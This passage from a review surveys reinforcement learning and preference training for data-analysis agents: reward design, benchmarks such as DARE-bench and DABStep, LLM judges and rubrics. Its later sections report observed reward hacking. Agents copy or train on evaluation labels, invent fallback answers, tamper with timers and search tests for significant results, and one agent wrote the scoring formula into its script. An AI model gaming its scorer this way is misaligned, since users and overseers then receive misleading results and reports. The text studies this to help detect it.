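| A | Yes | 120 | 170 |
| B | Yes | 40 | 90 |
| C | No | 80 | 80 |
| D | No | 30 | 30 |

The agent proposes two features, "loyalty points on 30 June" and "total loyalty points", and its code reads the second from the September table. Using the June points, customer A ranks above both lost customers, C and D, but B ranks above only one of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Using the September points, A and B both rank above C and D, so the AUC is 1.

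A metric-ranked dataset would therefore mark "total loyalty points" as chosen. An analyst would reject it because the extra 50 points come from the repeat order that the shop is trying to predict. When the shop uses the model this June, no customer will have those points yet, so the model won't repeat its perfect score. DPO on this pair would teach the agent to leave out "on 30 June", the words that made the other proposal valid.

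Testing on held-out customers would not reveal the error, since their points include later orders too. A few such features can also affect many pairs. If three of 30 proposals leak and have the three highest AUCs, a leaking proposal wins 84 of the 435 pairs.

A program can catch some leaks by deleting every row dated after the prediction date and recalculating the feature. If the value changes, the feature used data from after that date. The Ethereum totals would fail this check. The check doesn't work if the shop's table stores only each customer's current balance, because there are no later rows to delete. Somebody then has to know when that column was last updated.

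### What else the metric leaves out

Interpretability matters whenever someone has to act on a prediction or defend it. A shop manager may prefer a rule like "customers who haven't ordered for 60 days rarely return" to a slightly more accurate formula that combines nine columns. Ranking the pair by AUC marks the formula as preferred even if its AUC is only 0.001 higher.

Fairness can conflict with accuracy more directly. A customer's postcode may predict repayment, but it may also stand in for income or ethnicity. One of FeRG-LLM's test datasets records whether a bank approved credit card applications. A feature that helps predict the bank's past decisions raises the AUC on this dataset even if those decisions were unfair.

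Features also have to be kept up to date. If one requires a daily download of weather data from another company, somebody must pay for it and repair the connection when it breaks. An experienced analyst might accept an AUC 0.002 lower to avoid that.

The metric also depends on how the data is split. If a customer has five orders and the agent divides the orders at random, some will probably end up in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then score well by recognising the customer. An analyst would keep each customer's orders in the same set, or train on earlier months and test on later ones. If the agent chooses the split and its reward is the resulting score, training may favour splits that inflate the score.

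Experts will disagree about some of these trade-offs, particularly between simplicity and accuracy, but they should rarely disagree about a clear leak.

### DARE-bench and exact rewards

In *DARE-bench*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 6,300 tasks from public Kaggle datasets and kept 352 for testing. Their agent writes and runs code over several turns and must save a file of predictions, which makes it closer to a full analysis agent than FeRG-LLM is.

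Some tasks test whether the agent can follow instructions. The agent gets a detailed workflow, which might specify how to remove bad values, which model to fit and which random seed to use. Its predictions must exactly match those of a reference script. The other tasks test modelling. The agent can use any method and is scored on how well it predicts the real outcomes.

For an instruction task, the reward is 1.1 if the predictions match, 0.1 if the agent saves predictions that don't match, and zero if it saves none. For a modelling task, the reward is 0.1 plus a score between 0 and 1. For classification, the score is macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. For regression and forecasting, it is R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, with negative values set to zero.

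Shu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on these rewards with GRPO, using eight runs per task. They found that dividing by the group's standard deviation made training unstable, so they removed that step, as Dr. GRPO does. The instability fits the concern that GRPO magnifies small differences between decimal rewards, although the same change didn't prevent the crash on WebShop.

The reported total rose from 4.39 to 37.40 out of 100:

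| Task | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, following instructions | 3.6 | 39.0 |
| Classification, free modelling | 5.2 | 39.4 |
| Regression, following instructions | 0.7 | 31.9 |
| Regression, free modelling | 3.3 | 37.0 |
| Forecasting with other columns available | 7.0 | 32.3 |
| Forecasting from dates and names only | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The total differs from the plain average of these six scores, which rises from 3.3 before training to 30.3 after, but both improve eight- or ninefold.

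Most of the improvement came from finishing the task more often. Shu and colleagues counted 1,016 failures before training and 590 after. If these counts cover all 1,056 test attempts (three per task), the untrained model failed 96% of the time. Among modelling attempts that produced usable predictions, prediction quality rose from 54 to 63 out of 100. Dividing the average modelling score by that quality suggests that the share of such attempts rose about sixfold, from roughly 7% to 45%. The charts from RL-Text2Vis also improved mostly because fewer scripts crashed.

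The training did carry over to another benchmark. On modelling tasks adapted from DSBench, the same model's accuracy rose from 18% to 40%.

The two forecasting rows differ in how much leakage the test data allows. In the first, the data includes columns such as weather or prices for the dates the agent has to forecast. In the second, Shu and colleagues remove everything except the date and the name of the thing being forecast, which is closer to what a forecaster would know. Every model they tested did much worse on the second test. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because some of the removed columns, such as public holidays, would be known in advance, and many answers failed because of their format. Still, anyone who saw only the first score could badly overestimate how well the agent forecasts.

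In *Building Reliable Data Science Agents with DARE-Bench and PRISM-DS* (2026), Snowflake, whose researchers co-wrote the DARE-bench paper, explains the choice of rewards. The company wanted reproducible results that didn't depend on the opinion of a person or a judge model. Exact checks also let the researchers build thousands of tasks with little human work. Snowflake's claim that "noisy reward signals simply cannot support stable training" is too strong, given that RL-Text2Vis improved with rewards from judge models and DARE-bench doesn't compare its rewards with human preferences.

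The instruction tasks measure part of what a predictive score misses, because the instructions can specify an analyst's choice of method. SFT on modelling tasks alone lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's score for following instructions in classification from 17.1 to 11.7. SFT on instruction tasks alone lowered its score for free modelling in classification from 30.7 to 22.4. Training on both types of task raised both scores.

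But these tasks only train an agent to carry out a given plan. The plans came from an automated process that used language models, not from data scientists choosing between alternatives. An agent could learn to follow them perfectly and still choose badly when it has no plan to follow.

### When every attempt trains a model

Other researchers have trained agents for machine-learning engineering, where the agent builds and improves predictive models, often for Kaggle competitions. The main practical problem is that one turn can take minutes or hours. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai et al., 2025) and *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) used PPO. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu et al., 2026) and *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) used GRPO.

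| Work | Algorithm | Each attempt covers | How it limits the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | PPO | One step | Starts from stored situations in earlier runs |
| Yang and colleagues | PPO | One complete script | Updates the model while slow scripts are still running |
| Cai and colleagues | GRPO | One step | Reuses the agent's own earlier work as starting points |
| Zhou and colleagues | GRPO | A whole run | Replaces large datasets with tiny artificial ones |

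Liu and colleagues collected 10,000 runs on nine tasks from an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these runs with SFT, then trained it to choose the next step in 10,000 situations taken from them. On ten new tasks, the trained agent improved the starting script's score by 15.9% on average, compared with 2.9% when they trained on whole runs for the same number of updates. These averages depend heavily on how bad the starting script was. Three of the 13 tasks in the full comparison account for three-quarters of the total improvement, and none of those three is tabular. On one tabular competition, the gain was 0.2%.

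Their reward for a successful edit is the change in the metric, divided by the gap between the starting score and the best human score. Code that fails gets −1. This reward could punish an agent for removing a leaking column. Suppose the shop's model started with an AUC of 0.70, the best human score is 0.80, and a leaking column has pushed the agent's AUC to 0.94. If the agent removes the column, the AUC falls to 0.78 and the reward is −1.6, which is worse than the reward for code that fails. Competition organisers usually try to remove leaking columns beforehand, so this agent may rarely have faced the problem, but a company's own tables don't get that screening.

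Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 Kaggle tasks. With ordinary training, the agent came to favour scripts that finished quickly. On a task to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, it settled on a logistic regression only because it ran in under a second, although slower models scored higher.

They argue that fast scripts produce more updates in a given time, and correct for this by multiplying each update by the script's running time. Their formula implies that if the agent picks a one-second script and a 100-second script equally often, the fast one gets 100 times as many updates. But if each machine finishes one script before starting the next, both will finish equally often in the long run. The bias would then come from fast results arriving first and slow scripts timing out, and the correction could be too large. In practice,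 the correction led the agent to better but slower models such as gradient boosting, though running times still tended to fall.

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtract from the agent's reward what it would normally earn in the time it uses. If it normally earns 0.01 per minute, a 20-minute fit is worthwhile only if it earns more than 0.2. This suits a team that has a limited computing budget and wants the agent to prefer quick methods.

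Yang and colleagues also gave partial credit. A frozen copy of the model added print statements to each script, and a failed script received a slightly higher reward for each stage it completed, such as loading the data. Without partial credit, one agent learned to avoid machine learning. When asked to find the phrase that expressed the feeling in a tweet, it wrote the scoring formula into its script and searched each test tweet for the best match.

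The small model beat a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average, but the comparison was uneven because the small model was trained on the same task, with rewards from the same grader that scored the final results, and its reported score is the best of 128 scripts. The results show that training can find a high-scoring script for a particular task, but they are weak evidence of how the model would do on the shop's data.

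Cai and colleagues apply GRPO to single steps. As in RTPO, the agent tries several next steps from the same situation, and each result becomes a possible starting point for later training. To avoid wasting time on groups with equal rewards, they favour situations where the standard deviation of the rewards, multiplied by one minus their mean, is high. This value is 0.24 if four attempts score 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, and zero if all four score the same. After training, every submission by their 30-billion-parameter model was valid on a benchmark of Kaggle competitions, and its medal rate (how often it scored well enough for a medal) rose by 24.25%, apparently in percentage points.

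Zhou and colleagues could train on whole runs because their artificial tasks have only 50 to 200 rows. The small datasets cut the average time to execute a piece of code from nearly 200 seconds to under 15. Executed one after another, a group of eight runs with ten executions each would take under 20 minutes instead of more than four hours. On real competitions, their models' medal rates were 20% to 67% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained with SFT.

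Agents trained on tiny datasets may learn the wrong lessons about model choice, since a method that suits 200 rows may be a poor choice for 200,000. Scores on tiny datasets are also noisy. With 40 test rows split evenly between the two outcomes, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. Results on real competitions suggest that the agents learned something useful anyway, but don't show whether the agents got better at choosing models or just wrote more reliable code.

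### Learning from experts' choices

None of these studies trained a model on experts' choices between features or between predictive models, and none reports how often an agent's choices agree with an expert's. The "expert" runs in ML-Agent came from GPT-4o-mini. Cai and colleagues' reward uses the agent's rank among human competitors, which compares scores rather than judgement. Snowflake's other system, PRISM-DS, looks up techniques from 1,504 medal-winning notebooks while it works but doesn't train on them. Studies of expert choices, or of GRPO used only to generate features, may exist elsewhere. The October 2025 survey's suggestion that DPO and GRPO could bring these decisions closer to human judgement remains untested.

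A first test would be fairly cheap because FeRG-LLM's 3,480 pairs came from only 240 proposals. An analyst who spent five minutes checking the reasons and code of each proposal would finish in 20 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. The team could drop every proposal with a leak or a coding error before making any pairs, and each rejection would remove up to 29 bad comparisons. It could then ask the analyst to choose between proposals with almost the same AUC, where the metric gives little basis for a ranking and the analyst's preference would add the most.

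## Complete analyses and written reports

A complete analysis combines data cleaning, feature engineering, modeling and charts with a written account of what the results show. Few groups have trained one agent to do all of this. The best documented attempt is DeepAnalyze-8B, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2025 with its code and training data. The model's GRPO stage includes a reward for written reports.

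### From separate skills to whole runs

DeepAnalyze started as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. Its runs consist of five types of action, and the model chooses the next one by writing a marker. In Analyze, the model plans and reasons. In Understand, it describes the contents of a table or document. Code contains a script, Execute contains the interpreter's output, and Answer ends the run.

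Giving Understand its own action seems to help. Without it, accuracy fell from 38.9% to 31.8% on DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about payments data. According to *DABstep* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, the hard questions require several steps, such as filtering data, consulting reference tables and combining intermediate results.

Training had two stages. The first was SFT on about 470,000 examples of separate skills, mainly reasoning, reading tables and writing code. The second began with SFT on 20,000 complete runs and continued with GRPO on 15,000 further samples. Zhang and colleagues chose this order so that GRPO would have enough successes to reinforce.

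Language models also produced the complete runs, using databases from text-to-SQL benchmarks. One model wrote a task and a checklist, another solved the task, and a third checked the run against the checklist and accepted or rejected it.

### A reward that pays for extra turns

Any run in the wrong format gets −1. For tasks with a reference answer, the reward is:

R = ½ × (correct answer + quality of the interaction)

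The first term is 0 or 1 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so a correct answer scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5. A tidy run with a wrong answer therefore can't outscore an untidy one with the right answer. But if every answer in a group is wrong, the interaction score alone determines which runs GRPO reinforces.

Open-ended reports have no reference answer, so they use a different formula:

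R = ⅓ × (report score + min(turns / 10, 1) + successful turns / turns)

A judge model sets the report score by rating usefulness, richness, soundness, interpretability and readability. The second term grows with each turn up to the tenth. The third is the share of turns that succeed, presumably meaning that the code ran without error.

The second term sensibly discourages the model from writing a fluent report on the shop's table with hardly any analysis behind it. But it rewards any successful turn, including one that prints the same table again. Zhang and colleagues don't give the scale of the report score. If it runs from 0 to 1, like the other terms, an extra successful turn is worth as much as a 0.1 increase in the report score.

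Suppose the agent makes three attempts at the report on falling revenue:

| Run | Turns | Successful turns | Report score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short analysis, good report | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.77 | −1.34 |
| Padded analysis, mediocre report | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Long analysis with three errors, good report | 10 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.07 |

GRPO would discourage the short analysis and slightly reinforce the padded one, even though the short analysis has a report as good as any in the group. This bias toward longer runs disappears once every run in a group takes at least ten turns, because the second term is then the same for all of them. It is strongest on simple requests that need only a few turns.

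The third term encourages working code, but a turn that silently overwrites the price column still counts as a success. An agent can also raise its success rate by adding trivial commands. If two of its ten turns fail, the rate is 80%, and ten more turns that only print column names would raise it to 90%.

If nine turns succeed and the tenth fails, the two terms cancel, because the agent gains 0.1 for the extra turn and loses 0.1 for the failure. Counting only turns that produce something the report uses would measure effort better but would be harder to automate.

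### What each stage contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested several combinations of the two stages. WikiTQ contains questions about Wikipedia tables, and DS-1000 contains 1,000 short coding problems.

| Training | WikiTQ (%) | DS-1000 (%) | DABStep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.5 | 30.4 | not reported |
| First stage only | 81.9 | 54.8 | 15.3 |
| Second stage only | 80.3 | 53.2 | 30.7 |
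| First-stage data mixed into the second stage | 82.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 |
| Both stages in order | 83.2 | 61.7 | 38.9 |

Most of the improvement on WikiTQ and DS-1000 came from the first stage. On DABStep, accuracy rose by 23.5 points after the second stage, which fits the idea that answering questions with many steps requires training on complete runs.

The second stage, which produced those 23.5 points, includes SFT on 20,000 runs as well as GRPO. These were the model's first examples of complete runs with the five actions, so they could explain much of the gain. In DataMind's training, SFT produced most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues report no result for the model after SFT on those runs and before GRPO. Testing that checkpoint would show how much GRPO added, and would require no new training.

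The evidence that training the stages in order helps is weaker than the paper suggests. Training in order beat mixing the data by two points on DABStep, or about nine questions, which could be chance. The 6.9-point difference on DS-1000 is more convincing.

DataSciBench, a benchmark that covers the whole process from preparing data to modelling, shows an uneven agent:

| Measure | DeepAnalyze-8B | GPT-4o |
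|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 61.11 | 64.51 |
| Data preparation | 71.68 | 75.93 |
| Data exploration | 58.62 | 69.33 |
| Plot validity | 67.86 | 56.14 |
| Data visualisation | 69.09 | 71.35 |
| Vision-language judge's score | 2.86 | 3.91 |
| Modelling | 33.33 | 57.67 |

DeepAnalyze drew valid plots more often than GPT-4o, but the vision-language judge scored it lower. As with RL-Text2Vis, a working chart was not necessarily a good one. DeepAnalyze's modelling score was no better than the 35.23 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model of similar size without this training. The paper concludes that DeepAnalyze outperforms the best closed models on 12 benchmarks, but the results in this table contradict that.

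Another benchmark, DSBench, shows a similar gap between finishing a model and building a good one. DeepAnalyze completed 90.63% of the modelling tasks and scored 39.4 for performance, while an agent based on GPT-4 completed 87.8% and scored 45.5. These completion rates may not cover the same tasks. All the other agents' rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 74, but DeepAnalyze's doesn't. It would fit 29 out of 32, so Zhang and colleagues may have tested DeepAnalyze on a subset.

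### Who judged the reports

To test report writing, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 tasks based on DABStep's payments data, ranging from data preparation to open-ended research. In all five categories, DeepAnalyze scored higher than the proprietary models with tools.

The judge was again a language model, which the paper calls state-of-the-art but doesn't name. The paper describes no human raters and doesn't specify whether the same model scored reports during training. The judge received the instruction, a checklist and the finished report, and scored the report's content and format from 1 to 5.

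These criteria are close to the ones in the training reward. Content (helpfulness and comprehensiveness) resembles the reward's usefulness and richness, and format (organisation and fluency) resembles its readability. The test therefore shows that DeepAnalyze learned to write reports that a language model rates highly on these qualities. The other systems had no such training, and Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepAnalyze's advantage in format to the report reward.

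The format scale also gives top marks for a "polished academic style" and lists many short sentences and bullet points as a weakness. A shop manager who wants to know why revenue fell might prefer short sentences and bullet points.

More seriously, the judge didn't see the data, the code or its output, so it couldn't check a report's figures.

One of the paper's own showcase reports illustrates the danger. DeepAnalyze was asked to prepare payments data for analysis. In its report, it recommends running some processing at off-peak hours for a "potential 15% energy cost reduction" and projects an 18% improvement in the accuracy of fee estimates and a 30% cut in the cost of resolving disputes. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work* (2026) describes the benchmark's files as covering transactions, fee rules and merchants, with two documents that explain them, so the agent almost certainly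 had no data on energy costs. Such figures can make a report look richer and more useful to a judge that sees only the text.

### Separate rewards for planning, coding and answering

DeepAnalyze's reward applies to a whole run. Mixture-of-Minds instead rewards the planner, coder and answerer separately and trains them in turn.

Training begins with the planner. For each question about a table, the planner writes eight plans, and an untrained coder writes four scripts for each plan. An untrained answerer then gives one answer per script. If any of a plan's four answers is correct, the plan becomes an example for GRPO to reward. The trained planner then writes the plans used to train the coder, and the trained planner and coder together produce the inputs used to train the answerer.

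Half of the coder's reward is for output that resembles the output of a successful script. The other half covers table operations, execution and format. The answerer's reward is 90% for exactly matching the reference answer and 10% for format.

A poor plan can still pass by luck. A plan that leads to a correct answer only 20% of the time has a 59% chance of producing at least one correct answer in four. Requiring two or three correct answers would filter out more poor plans but would also discard good plans for difficult questions.

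The results for Qwen3-32B on TableBench show where the method helped:

| System | Fact checking (%) | Numerical reasoning (%) | Data analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 81.3 | 72.5 | 20.1 |
| Three roles, untrained | 81.3 | 74.0 | 20.1 |
| Single model, GRPO | 86.5 | 80.1 | 21.8 |
| Three roles, trained in turn | 85.4 | 76.6 | 42.1 |

Training the planner, coder and answerer models in turn gave nearly twice the data-analysis score of GRPO on a single model, but slightly lower scores on the other two kinds of question. Training the planner and coder raised the data-analysis score from 20.1% to 34.3%, and then training the answerer raised it to 42.1%.

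On FinQA, a set of financial questions outside the training data, most of the three-role system's advantage over a single model came from dividing the work. The system scored 56.6% before training and 58.1% after, compared with 46.4% for a single model trained with GRPO. A smaller Llama model gained much more from the training, rising from 24.5% to 33.8%.

Even a well-checked reference can limit this approach. Zhou and colleagues found that some answers to causal questions in their training data gave only a correlation, much like a report that says discounts "caused" the fall in revenue. They used a language model to update 1,463 data-analysis answers and checked a sample by hand. An open-ended report has no single correct answer for identifying the good plans, so a judge would have to choose them.

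### Judges and rubrics in 2026

Later analysis agents mostly use programs to check whatever has a definite answer. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) trains a scientific coding agent with GRPO on 839 samples. Its reward is 0.9 for a correct result and 0.1 for the right format, with no judge.

*CRAFT* (2026) also uses GRPO, and its main reward comes from execution and unit tests. It adds rewards for orderly tool use and for agreement between the plan and the code, along with a judge's assessment of whether the answer fits the business purpose. Execution evidence limits how much the judge can contribute. This is safer than an unrestricted judge, since a persuasive explanation shouldn't make up for a query that returned the wrong result.

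*Sports Agent* (2026) uses a judge to reward open-ended analyses. The judge decides three times whether a run has resolved the request, and the reward is the share of positive decisions. For tasks with a reference query, the reward is based on execution instead.

Having the judge make three decisions per run reduces random error, but much of it remains. Suppose eight runs are equally mediocre and the judge approves each of them half the time. On average, one run will get three approvals and one will get none, so GRPO will reinforce one and discourage the other although they are equally good. *Sports Agent* discards groups whose rewards barely differ, but the rewards in this example will almost always differ enough to pass the filter. Repeated decisions also can't correct a consistent bias in the judge.

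A rubric, which is a list of criteria that the judge marks separately, can make the judge's task more definite. For the sales report, the criteria might be that the report states the comparison period, that every revenue figure in it appears in the code's output, and that it doesn't claim a cause without evidence. The judge needs to see the run as well as the report to check the second criterion.

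The best evidence for such rewards comes from search agents. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) compared GRPO that rewards only the final answer with a version that also rewards meeting rubric criteria and citing sources. When only the final answer was rewarded, the agent made fewer and fewer searches and often checked only the last few links in a chain of facts. By the end of training, it cited fewer pages and met fewer criteria than it had after SFT. The version with rubrics did better on both measures.

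DeepAnalyze's reward for turn count is also meant to discourage shortcuts, but it rewards activity rather than evidence. A rubric could reward evidence by giving an analysis agent credit for each claim it links to a specific piece of output. This seems promising for reports, but the experiment covered web search, where a cited page is easier to identify than the correct basis for a statistical claim.

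A model can also learn to exploit weaknesses in a fixed rubric, so *AMARIS* (2026) revises the rubric during training. A language model reads individual runs, looks for signs of exploitation such as keyword stuffing or unnecessary length, and then proposes either a repair to the rubric or a higher standard.

Rubrics can also help without changing the agent's weights. In *AdaPRA* (2026), a supervisor uses them to give a data-science agent feedback while it works, and can run code to check the agent's work. Some criteria concern the spread of the agent's predictions, which would reveal a model that predicts nearly the same value for everyone.

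On the easier set of prediction tasks, better tools and a persistent workspace raised the agent's average percentile from 44.5 to 60.8, and supervision added 8.2 points. On the harder set, the tools added 4.2 points and supervision added 10.6. Gains this large make it risky to compare a trained agent with an untrained one that has different tools. A fair test of DPO or GRPO would give both models the same workspace, time limit and supervision.

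None of these systems uses DPO, and there seems to be no published test of DPO on pairs of complete reports written by analysis agents.

### Current standings

DeepAnalyze's comparison with GPT-4o is now mainly of historical interest. In *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, Plotly, which sells analysis software, gave the same 43-item exam to models from GPT-4o through GPT-5.6 Sol and later. No model earned an A until July 2026, and by November four models had passed every item.

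The current leader on DABStep is harder to name. These are some of the published results on its hard questions:

| System | Hard questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Best agent in the original 2025 paper | 14.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, entered by Hugging Face | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.4, entered by Adyen | 22.2 |
| Google's simple baseline | 26 |
| DeepAnalyze-8B | 32.8 |
| DS-PlaVer, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.2 |
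| DataAgent | 50.8 |

The two highest figures come from *Data Agents* (2026), which presents DataAgent and ranks it first. In March, NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) had also claimed first place. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* can't be used to confirm which system ranks first, because its organisers have stopped validating new entries while they prepare a second version. Anyone can still submit results to the unvalidated board.

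*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work* puts credible named entries at 20–26% and gives good reasons to be cautious about higher scores. It recovered the answers to 59 hard questions from public sources that an agent could also read. The benchmark also creates many questions from a smaller set by changing details such as the merchant or month, and 294 of the 332 hard questions the paper used concern fees. A system that masters the fee rules can therefore score well without being good at data analysis in general.

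NVIDIA's method exploits this repetition. *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist*, daily.dev's summary of the company's post, says that a large model first writes reusable functions from representative tasks. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then uses these functions to answer questions. The method stores what it learns as code, so it doesn't need DPO or GRPO. This is a sensible way to handle a company's recurring questions, but it makes the score hard to compare fairly with that of DeepAnalyze, which learned from other databases.

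None of this shows that DeepAnalyze's score is invalid. Training could really have enabled an 8-billion-parameter model to beat an entry based on the much newer GPT-5.4. But on DABStep's easy questions, DeepAnalyze got 70.8% right, while GPT-4.1 without special training got 80.6%.

Results on newer benchmarks also differ on how much work remains. The Data Agent Benchmark has 54 queries across 12 datasets. *The Data Agent Benchmark*, by PromptQL, a company that helped create the benchmark, reports that the best model in the original study failed 62% of the time. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) reports scores of 94.7% for its own system and 84.1% for a conventional version, compared with 55.5% for the benchmark's reference agent, which is based on Claude Opus 4.6.

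Agents still score lower on specialised work. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* on 19 November 2026, with 69.5% on tasks for financial analysts. In Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents*, the best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Snowflake's own agent software, solved 73.8% of tasks on a first attempt but only 64.1% in all three attempts. The second figure would matter more to a manager who requests the same report every month.

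### What makers disclose about training

Research groups often publish enough detail for others to examine what an agent learned to do. Zhang and colleagues released all their training data, and *Sports Agent* and *CRAFT* describe the components of their rewards. Leaderboard entries usually include the names of the model and the software around it, but not how much of the model's training involved data analysis. The general-purpose models at the top have probably had extensive preference training and reinforcement learning, so their scores can't serve as results for untrained agents.

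Commercial products can be even harder to assess. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a data agent for ChatGPT Work that investigates changes in company data and turns the findings into dashboards and recommendations. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reported that OpenAI published no benchmark with it, although its rival Databricks released one the same week. A company choosing between such products would have to test them on its own data, and even then it couldn't tell whether a better report came from training, a stronger base model or easier access to the right tables.

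## Checking whether the agent improved or learned to please its scorer

A team that trains its own agent can compare it with the version it started from. The training score is a poor basis for that comparison, because the agent may have learned to raise the score without improving its analyses. Researchers call this reward exploitation or reward hacking, and it doesn't require intent. If confident sentences score higher than careful ones, GRPO reinforces the confident ones even if their figures are wrong.

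### Forms it can take in data analysis

When a data-analysis agent exploits its scorer, the result can look like good work. A judge that sees only the image may give full marks to a clear chart of the wrong column. A report can repeat its findings in new words and gain points from a judge that favours length. DeepAnalyze's reward for extra turns creates a similar incentive to pad.

An agent can also try many tests and report only the one that succeeds. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how researchers do this by varying which data they include, how they code variables and which test they use until a result is significant. An agent could do it much faster. If it runs 20 independent tests on sales data that contain no real effects, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. A judge that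 reads only the report can't detect the other 19 tests.

Tuning to the validation set (labelled data set aside for comparing models) has a similar effect. If the agent tries hundreds of settings and keeps the one that scores best on this data, part of that score is luck. The agent can also cheat more directly by training on the labels or copying them into its predictions.

### Cases that researchers have observed

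The largest set of observed cases comes from *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 coding agents on 34 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle. Each workspace contained a public evaluation file with its labels, and for up to 30 rounds the agent received messages demanding a higher score on that file. In 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), the agent used the labels as a shortcut. (The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462 and doesn't explain the difference.) Most of these agents copied the labels or trained on them. In about a tenth of the exploitative rounds, the agent tuned settings to the evaluation file.

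To find these cases, Chen and colleagues had the smaller model GPT-5 mini review every round, then had GPT-5.4 inspect the rounds it flagged. People also checked a sample of 214 rounds, and GPT-5.4 agreed with their majority judgment on 197. Of its 17 errors, 15 were missed exploits, so the true number of exploits is probably higher. In a smaller test on census data, a hidden evaluation set would have been enough to reveal the problem, because accuracy reached 100% on the public file but only about 81% on the hidden data.

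Testing on hidden data doesn't always expose the problem, however. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), some agents broke the rules by training on the labelled evaluation file. Their models scored 0.786 to 0.829 on hidden data, while the best model from a run that followed the rules scored 0.770. The extra labels helped because they came from the same year as the hidden data. Someone has to read the code to catch such runs.

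In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve published results in 48 research repositories. Its audit found cheating with one type of agent software and none with another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports a cheating rate as high as 47.9% in one group of configurations. The software around a model may therefore strongly affect how often it cheats, although *DeltaML-Bench* warns that the software with no detected cheating might not prevent it elsewhere.

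In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents tried to reproduce analyses from astrophysics papers. Human experts who read early runs noticed that agents sometimes made up a "best-guess fallback" answer, often after several failed attempts. The researchers saw no such cases in their final runs, after improving the prompts and the masking of the papers. They also found that a language model prompted to look for guessing could catch most cases.

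*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises similar reports from METR, which evaluates AI models. On machine-learning research tasks, models exploited visible tests, used cached answers and tampered with the timer that measured their code's speed.

These studies tested existing models, so they don't show what DPO or GRPO would teach an analysis agent. *EvalSafetyGap* does cite one suggestive comparison, from a benchmark for reward hacking with tools. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning.

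### Cases that remain possible

There is less evidence that agents search for convenient results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two coding agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result that best supported a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported it rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both changes could be due to chance. The instruction mainly affected the first agent's final verdicts. The second agent accepted either of two estimates as enough support in five of 20 runs, up from one. An agent rewarded for striking findings might learn to search harder, but nobody seems to have tested this.

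Padding has occurred in general writing tasks. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) used GRPO to train small models to write free-form answers. People and a judge model mostly ranked the models alike, but people ranked one model with long-winded answers lower than the judge did. RL-Text2Vis's chart scores rose much more than its share of correct answers, which suggests it may have produced polished charts of wrong numbers but doesn't prove it.

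### When the score rises and quality falls

Training can improve an agent at first and then make it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage where raising the training score lowers the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, carried out the classic measurement. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used those to train a language model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed this curve:

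R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (β is not the KL coefficient from earlier formulas). Quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.5, it would peak at d = 2.7 and return to its starting level at d = 7.4. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because it limited how far the model moved but didn't improve quality at any given distance.

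If true quality falls while the score rises, the agent has probably found a weakness in the scorer. Gao and colleagues show that when a scorer's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, true quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. If those errors vary as much as quality does, true quality rises half as much as the score.

DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of people's. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

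In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2022 experiment to use LLM judges and GRPO. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and tuned smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the pattern from the 2022 experiment appeared again.

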